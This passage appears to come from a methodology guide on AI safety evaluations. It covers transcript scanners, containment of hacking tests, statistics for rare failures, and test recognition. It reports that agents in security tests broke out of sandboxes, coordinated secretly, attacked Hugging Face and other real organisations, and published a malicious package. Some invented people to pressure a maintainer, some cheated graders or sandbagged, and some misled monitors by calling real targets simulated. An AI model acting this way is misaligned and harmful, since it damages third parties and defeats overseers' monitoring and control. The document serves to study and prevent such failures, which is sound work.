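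Kirgis and colleagues had much the same experience with the airline test. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the tasks that their manual review found flawed, but only 66% of the tasks it flagged were flawed according to that review. Automatically removing every task it flagged would have thrown out 12 sound ones.

Dubois and colleagues report much better results for their refusal scanner, which correctly categorised 99% of a set of 400 transcripts. That figure needs some caution because a single researcher labelled the set, and they identify the scanner as GPT-5 in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. They also refined the scanner after looking at these results and retested it on the same set, which was then no longer an independent check. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, so a scanner for subtle cheating will probably do worse.

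Testers may have too few examples of rare behaviour to check a scanner properly. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of manually reviewed transcripts, for such checks. It includes runs in which models cheat or deliberately underperform, either unprompted or because researchers told them to, and ordinary runs to test for false alarms.

The American centre found that its scanners became much more reliable when it gave them each task's intended solution. Without that information, scanners had mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating in hacking challenges, where flags can be hidden in odd places. The centre also suggests starting with a scanner that reports too many cases, having people review the results, and tightening the criteria over time. It uses several models as reviewers, since disagreement between them is often a sign that a rule is unclear.

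Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what a review is for before building the scanner. If testers want to know whether a model ever deletes a database, they should miss as few cases as possible, because people can easily dismiss false alarms. If they want to estimate how much cheating raised a score, false alarms matter too. They should also compare successful and failed runs. If a model cheats often but almost always fails anyway, it may be worrying, but cheating won't have raised its score much.

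One objection to using language models to check other language models is that the checkers need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task with thousands of steps. This is reasonable for an open refusal or a web search, but less convincing when a model hides what it is doing, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, though its reviewers may have missed some.

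Outsiders can help if they have access to the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release them by default, with restricted access where they contain secrets or private data, and propose a public register of the known faults in each benchmark. SWE-bench already publishes transcripts from its leaderboard. When users discovered that models could find fixes in a project's history, others used the transcripts to work out how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

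## Keeping dangerous tests contained

A test of hacking ability can itself cause harm. To find out what a model can do, testers switch off the filters that protect the public product, give the model tools and tell it to carry out real attacks on imitation targets. They confine it to those targets mostly through configuration, such as the settings that determine which computers it can reach. If one of those settings is wrong, a model following its instructions may attack a real company.

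Even a rare failure matters, because testers run these tests many thousands of times and the tests favour models that keep trying to get around obstacles, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations or people during security tests.

### Agents that broke out of a sealed environment

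OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. It wanted to learn what its unreleased models could do and choose safeguards for them accordingly. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access, but they could install software through a service on OpenAI's internal network that could reach the internet.

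According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. They also left each other messages there, although each was supposed to work alone. While looking for solutions to their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Separately, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

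OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who fixed an outage of the service in early July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to read models' written reasoning during much of its training, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

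Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and this 22% made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

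OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Internet access left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to find a flag in a fictional setting and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because Irregular's test environment was misconfigured and neither company had noticed.

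In the first incident, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it before the registry removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages, but the model used credentials from one of them to enter that firm's database.

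The other two incidents began when a model lost access to its target. An internal research model was partway through a task when the target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for it, attacked an unrelated company, and stopped after recognising that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

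OpenAI (2026) reports a similar accident, in which a fictional name in one of Irregular's tests matched a real web address and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Irregular also ran the environment in a case Meta disclosed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. One supplier's mistakes can therefore affect several developers, even if the developers' own systems are secure.

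### Internet access left on deliberately

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total, with the developers' security filters turned off. The models had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks to attack and some systems that were off limits, but not what the models were allowed to do online.

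AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that models took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

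AISI had given all the models internet access, so none escaped its sandbox to get online. AISI had relied on the models not to use that access against real people. It says this was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it should have reconsidered sooner as they improved.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. But one agent had left public instructions and reusable accounts online, which later agents found and used. The nine runs weren't independent, so 21% may be a poor estimate of how often a single run would go wrong.

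In a separate case, a model given the accidentally unsolvable task described earlier tried to get into AISI's own systems. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems, and has since strengthened its own.

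### Containing the next test

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security filters to follow the same practices it uses itself. By default, the test environment should have no connection to anything except the model, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Checking the settings alone wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

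Testers also need to confirm that every target is an imitation. For the plant test, they could check whether the fictional company's name or web address belongs to anyone, then try to reach outside systems from the model's starting point. A check from the testers' own computers could miss a connection that is open only from an imitation machine.

Anthropic and AISI now call for checks that tasks are solvable. The 24-hour shutdown shows that a task must also stay solvable for the whole run. Some tests can't meet this standard, because nobody knows whether the flaw the model is told to find exists. In those tests, it is especially important to give the model a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

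The prompt should state the limits of the exercise as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the model discovers a connection, whereas "You do not have internet access" gives it a reason to think the connection is simulated. But even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long run. In replays of Mythos 5's attack, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

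Evaluators also need live monitoring that can stop a run. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so automatic blocking is safer where false alarms are rare enough to make it practical.

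A model's reasoning can mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But always removing the reasoning would be a mistake, since the same monitor probably caught the research model's attack only because the model had written about the harm. Testers could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

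Limiting credentials reduces the damage if the other measures fail. Anthropic tells partners to store its models' API keys outside the test environment. Any passwords inside the environment should work only on the imitation systems and expire when the run ends.

Finally, evaluators should tell affected organisations quickly and give outsiders enough information to check their account. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the attacks. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excludes the warning signs in May and the final days of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts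 from outside the period of its incidents. Irregular has promised a white paper on secure testing, but a critic quoted by The Record said that nothing in the company's public statement was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

### What isolation costs

AISI had a good reason to leave internet access on, since a model without it may fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world. Strict isolation can therefore make a test safer to run but lead evaluators to underestimate how dangerous the model is.

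Saved web pages, lists of approved sites and preinstalled tools can restore much of the realism lost to isolation. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges for this purpose. To estimate how much isolation still lowers scores, testers could run a set of low-risk tasks with and without access to the approved sites. If a model solves 30 of 50 tasks with access and 22 without it, a low score from a sealed test needs a wide safety margin. This comparison won't help with attacks that depend on deceiving strangers or using live services, which testers would have to simulate.

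Monitoring can also interfere with the measurement. Anthropic's public security filters would have blocked its first three incidents, but they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session, so a hacking test with those filters on would measure very little. A monitor for evaluations has to permit attacks on the imitation network and block the same attacks elsewhere, so testers must specify exactly which systems are in scope.

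### What an incident says about the model

These incidents are strong evidence of ability because the models broke into real systems with nobody guiding them. The level of ability varied. OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws, while the Claude models in Anthropic's first three incidents used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

These incidents are weaker evidence of what a model tends to do in ordinary use, because testers had told the models to attack and, in Anthropic's tests, had given them false information about the internet and no limits on where to look. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic initially described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models act as their developers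 intend.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the runs with edited evidence, including the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. When the evidence there included signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package.

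Opus 4.7 responded more to information about permission. It already recognised that the company was real, and further evidence of this made little difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut how often it engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut this to zero. The missing instructions therefore explain much of Opus 4.7's behaviour but less of Mythos 5's. But the replays began partway through an attack, so they may exaggerate how readily either model would start one.

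A single run can also make a model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke misconduct, and the newer models took such actions only when their output correctly described the setting as fake.

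The surrounding system also affects the risk. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, its model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and scaffold. An ordinary ChatGPT user therefore faces a much lower risk than the July incident might suggest. The incident is a better guide to the risk for a company that runs a similar model in its own scaffold, with the filters off, on a task the model may be unable to finish.

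## Sample size, error bars and rare events

In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. Even if those runs had been independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Every rate from a safety test has a margin of error. Its size depends largely on how many separate tasks the testers used, which is often far fewer than the number of runs.

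### The margin around a score

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if testers repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. If testers calculated an interval this way for every test, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

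The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Even with 400 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 50% would still run from about 45% to 55%.

In the water-company example, the first team captured 6 of 40 flags, which gives an interval of roughly 7% to 29%. Chance alone can't easily explain a score so far below the threshold of 20 flags, and the cause was poor elicitation. The second team captured 23 flags, for an interval of about 42% to 71%. The model has crossed the threshold if it means 20 of these particular 40 networks. If the threshold stands for half of all networks like these, the model has probably crossed it, but the test can't confirm this because the interval extends below 50%.

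*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) separates these two readings. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety decisions almost always need generalized accuracy, because attackers will face different networks from the 40 in the test.

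### More tasks or more runs

A model's average score depends on which tasks testers select, because some are harder than others. It also varies between runs, because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If testers run each of n tasks K times, the standard error of the average is √((B + W/K)/n), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Increasing K reduces only the W/K term.

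Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. The variance between tasks (B) is then 1/12, and the average variance within a task (W) is 1/6. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points with one run each, about 3.5 with four runs each, and 2.9 with unlimited runs. Adding 200 new tasks and running all 300 once would also bring it down to 2.9.

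A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. With ten runs on each of the 100 tasks, using n = 1,000 in the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The real figure is about 3.2, so the reported interval would be half as wide as it should be.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to remove the variation between runs. In his example of a true-or-false test, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at the normal setting would always answer it correctly at temperature zero, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. This triples the variance between questions and brings the standard error on 100 questions back to 5 points. The testers would also be measuring a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

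When there are results from several AI models, statistical models can separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST demonstrates one such method, a generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models. It estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set that used small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set that tested formal logic, scores differed less between questions, but the models were less consistent on any given question. Extra repeats would therefore help more with the logic problems than with the tables, and extra questions would help less.

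AISI has built a related tool, HiBayES. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise on hacking tests in which several governments' institutes used it. These methods can produce narrower intervals from the same data, but they need extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across tasks, and the intervals may be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

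### Tasks that come in families

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage of text, or by making ten versions of a network with different names and passwords. A model that can break into one version can probably break into the others.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how closely scores agree within each family of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error for Anthropic's models was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so testers can't apply the same correction to every test.

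For families of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The correlation ρ is 0 if tasks in a family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose the 50 imitation plant networks are really five designs with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The variance grows by a factor of 5.5, so the 50 networks are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

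Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss of precision by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems and comparing their scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was no wider for the ten-template sets, and it contained their true score only 51% of the time. Those results come from one small model, but Qiu also used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks from the same software project were much less alike than variants of the same template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random.

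Clustered errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of families. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from a single project, a method that resamples whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because the test had no information about how much projects differ. Estimating ρ from earlier systems' results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly brought coverage back to about 94–95%. Testers often have such results from a new model's predecessors.

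### Comparing two models

Two models tested on the same tasks tend to do poorly on the same ones, so comparing their results task by task removes much of the noise from the choice of tasks. This requires no extra testing.

Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks and model B solves 60. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference is about −4 to 24, so B might be no better. Now suppose we compare the results task by task: both models solved 45, only A solved 5, only B solved 15, and neither solved the other 35. The standard error of the difference then depends on the 20 tasks where the models disagree, and the interval narrows to roughly 1.5 to 18.5 points, so B is probably better.

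Giving both models the same tasks helps just as much when testers are planning a test. A power analysis calculates the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and the International Network recommends using one to judge whether a benchmark has enough items. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference, testers would need about 390 tasks per model if each model got different tasks, but only about 155 if both got the same ones. A paired comparison requires results for each task, though, and many reports give only the average.

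### Small test sets

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. This approximation fails when there are few results or when the rate is near 0 or 100%. A model that solves 1 of 20 tasks gets an interval from −5% to 15%, and one that solves none gets an interval of zero width, even though 20 failures don't prove that success is impossible.

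Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests for which they knew the true success rate. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller sets. For independent questions, they recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval corrects the formula for small samples and never goes below 0 or above 100%. For 1 success in 20, it runs from about 1% to 24%. A Bayesian interval combines the results with a stated prior view of which rates are plausible.

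A third option, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary, which can be useful caution in a safety test. When tasks come in small families, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage and that Bayesian methods were easier to adapt. The two papers agree that the standard formulas work well for large benchmarks, but most dangerous-capability tests are small because expert-written tasks are expensive.

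*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a toolkit for small evaluations. It doesn't use Bayesian methods but acknowledges their appeal when data are scarce. It also notes that no one has yet studied whether good intervals change the decisions of people who use the toolkit.

### Ten attempts at one network

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

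The apparent doubling in the model's success rate could easily be due to chance. The exact 95% intervals, about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second, overlap a great deal. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct test also gives little evidence of one. If the two versions were equally able, the nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed around 42 attempts with each version, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

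Other evidence makes an improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, this gap alone would be weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. But two gaps in the same direction are more convincing than one. AISI describes the newer checkpoint's results as stronger, which is probably right, though the increase from 3 to 6 is not enough to support that claim by itself.

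The same caution applies to comparisons between different companies' models. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but that doesn't prove it was weaker than the newer Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the claims about Mythos point to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of security benchmarks.

Counting steps uses more of the data than counting completed attempts, because it distinguishes a model that stalls at step 10 from one that stalls at step 30. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But ten attempts at 32 steps don't amount to 320 independent results, because a model that can't get past step 10 never attempts the later steps.

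All these intervals also measure only the chance variation between runs on one network. Running The Last Ones a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the model's success rate on that network but would not show how it would do on another company's network. AISI leaves its cyber ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it has only two of them.

### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

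| Clean runs | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate could be zero. The limit holds only if the test resembles real use, the runs are independent, and the grader catches the failures. A thousand prompts built from ten templates may provide little more information than ten prompts. If the grader misses half of the failures, 1,000 runs with no recorded failures are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

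A test that finds no failures can still be strong evidence about common ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares pairs of possible failure rates. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output for 1% of prompts or for 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. Kaur, who works at a security company, concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

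Using better attackers can reduce the number of prompts needed. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that team fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% case. But if a team breaks nearly every system, dangerous or acceptable, its failure to break one provides little evidence. Testers seldom know these rates, although they could estimate them by giving the team some systems with known weaknesses and some that have withstood earlier attacks.

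### Predicting failures too rare to see

A test of 1,000 prompts can reveal more about rare failures if it measures each prompt's chance of causing one. A prompt that gets a refusal every time in a small test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured these chances and used the highest ones to predict how high the chance would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

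Suppose the worst prompt in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a typical thousand has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers take logarithms twice of the ten highest chances in the test, fit a line through the results, and extend it.

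The forecasting method was tested on two Claude models and their base versions, with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Results from 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores, was too low 72% of the time.

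The forecast depends on the rare prompts continuing the pattern of the ten worst ones in the test. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so a completely new kind of jailbreak would break that pattern, as would users who learn from their failures. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only roughly tracks useful help. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase, so these results don't support forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion, which is a millionfold increase.

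Testers may also worry about kinds of failure they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to an unseen species. The classic estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals observed. If 1,000 test sessions with a coding agent reveal six kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.6%.

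A developer will probably check this estimate during testing and stop once it looks low enough. This makes an ordinary 95% limit unreliable, because each check is another chance for the estimate to fall below the target by luck. Li and colleagues construct a limit that holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so the developer can check as often as it likes. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was also tighter than one based on the classic estimate.

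The guarantee holds only if the test sessions represent real use, or differ from it in known ways, and evaluators apply a consistent rule for deciding when a failure is new. It also doesn't cover severity, so a 0.1% chance of a new kind of failure could mean a badly formatted file or a deleted database. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a day would still be expected to produce failures that testing had not revealed.

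### Many tests and selective reporting

A developer that tests for 20 hazards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and use the result as a stricter limit for significance. That suits a developer claiming that a new safeguard works, but it can be dangerous when testers are looking for harm, because they may dismiss a real warning sign. They can instead use the 5% limit to decide what to investigate, then check whether any alarm recurs on new tasks.

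Reassuring results need the opposite adjustment. If the developer finds no failures in any of the 20 tests and wants 95% confidence in all its upper limits at once, the limit on each failure rate rises from 3/n, the rule of three, to about 6/n, where n is the number of runs per test. With 1,000 runs per hazard and no failures, each failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

Selective reporting does more damage because readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and its developer wants a clean set of 300 runs before release. The model has a 5% chance of passing. After each unsuccessful attempt, the developer makes a small change that has no effect and starts again. The chance of a clean set within ten attempts is about 40%. If the developer publishes only that set, it will appear to rule out a 1% failure rate. Readers need to know how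 many sets came before it and what changed between them.

Headline comparisons can mislead in a similar way. In an invented example from Miller, one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, but only its loss on the third is statistically significant.

### Reliability behind the average

An accurate average may not show how consistently a model behaves from one run to the next. For example, two models can both succeed 50% of the time even though one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task. A developer could give the first model only the tasks it can solve, but nobody can predict which of the second model's runs will fail.

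Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure this with an outcome consistency score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs and calculate (2p − 1)², then average the results across tasks. The first model scores 1, and the second would score 0 with unlimited runs. With the five runs per task they used, the second model would score about 0.2 by chance, so low scores need careful interpretation.

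One study tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and an airline customer-service test, leaving out airline tasks that an earlier review had found faulty. Accuracy rose much more than reliability over that period. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were also sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so other benchmarks or scaffolds might show a different pattern.

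Consistency matters less to an attacker who can keep trying than to a company that needs an agent to stay within its instructions on every run. For the attacker, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the company, even a low failure rate adds up over many runs. If an agent behaves properly in 99% of independent runs, the chance of 100 good runs in a row is only 37%.

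Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. Their separate safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their severity and subtracts the result from 1. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. But this score is also an average, and it counts a high-severity violation as four times as bad as a low-severity one. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that exposes private data in 1% of them. A company would need the number of serious violations and the number of runs to tell these two agents apart.

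## Models that recognise a test or hold back

More runs make a result more precise, but they can't correct it if the model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It is mainly a problem for propensity tests. If a model leaves a safety check in place because it suspects that an examiner put it there, the result may not show what the model would do for a customer.

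Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can make capability tests unreliable. A model that could break into a network but pretends to be stuck will get a low score, and its developer may release it with too little protection.

A model may recognise every test and still try its hardest, or hide an ability without noticing any test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that training a model to stop refusing might only teach it to give poor answers without saying so. The remedies for the two problems also differ, because testers can train a model on the tested task to bring out a hidden ability, but training it to behave well in a propensity test would spoil the test.

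### Measuring awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a training run in which this kind of reasoning became more common. Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI and Schoen at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

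This method misses anything a model doesn't write down. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared GPT-5.2's remarks with a second measure, for which they had separate copies of the model read each transcript and classify it as a test or real use:

| Material | GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test | GPT-5.2 classified it as a test when asked |
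|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.018% | 5.38% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 99.99% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat | 1.2% | 100% |
| Four sets of capability tests | 0% | 98.9% to 100% |

The zeros for capability tests are unsurprising, because the monitor looked only for remarks about alignment tests. In the cheating tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in about one run in 80, but a broader monitor, which looked for any reasoning about how overseers would judge the work, flagged 76% of the runs. So GPT-5.2 showed awareness in 1%, 76% or 100% of much the same tests, depending on the measure.

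A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. It may not state an obvious fact, or its developer may withhold the model's full reasoning from outside testers.

Asking a model whether it is being tested has the opposite weakness, because the question itself raises the possibility. A correct answer shows that the model can tell the difference, not that it had noticed while working. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study that used 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models overestimated how often they were in a test, which is why testers need to include transcripts from real use. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research has since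 found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested by finding patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as "this text looks fake". Anthropic used tools that read these patterns on transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to adjust the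 audit's results.

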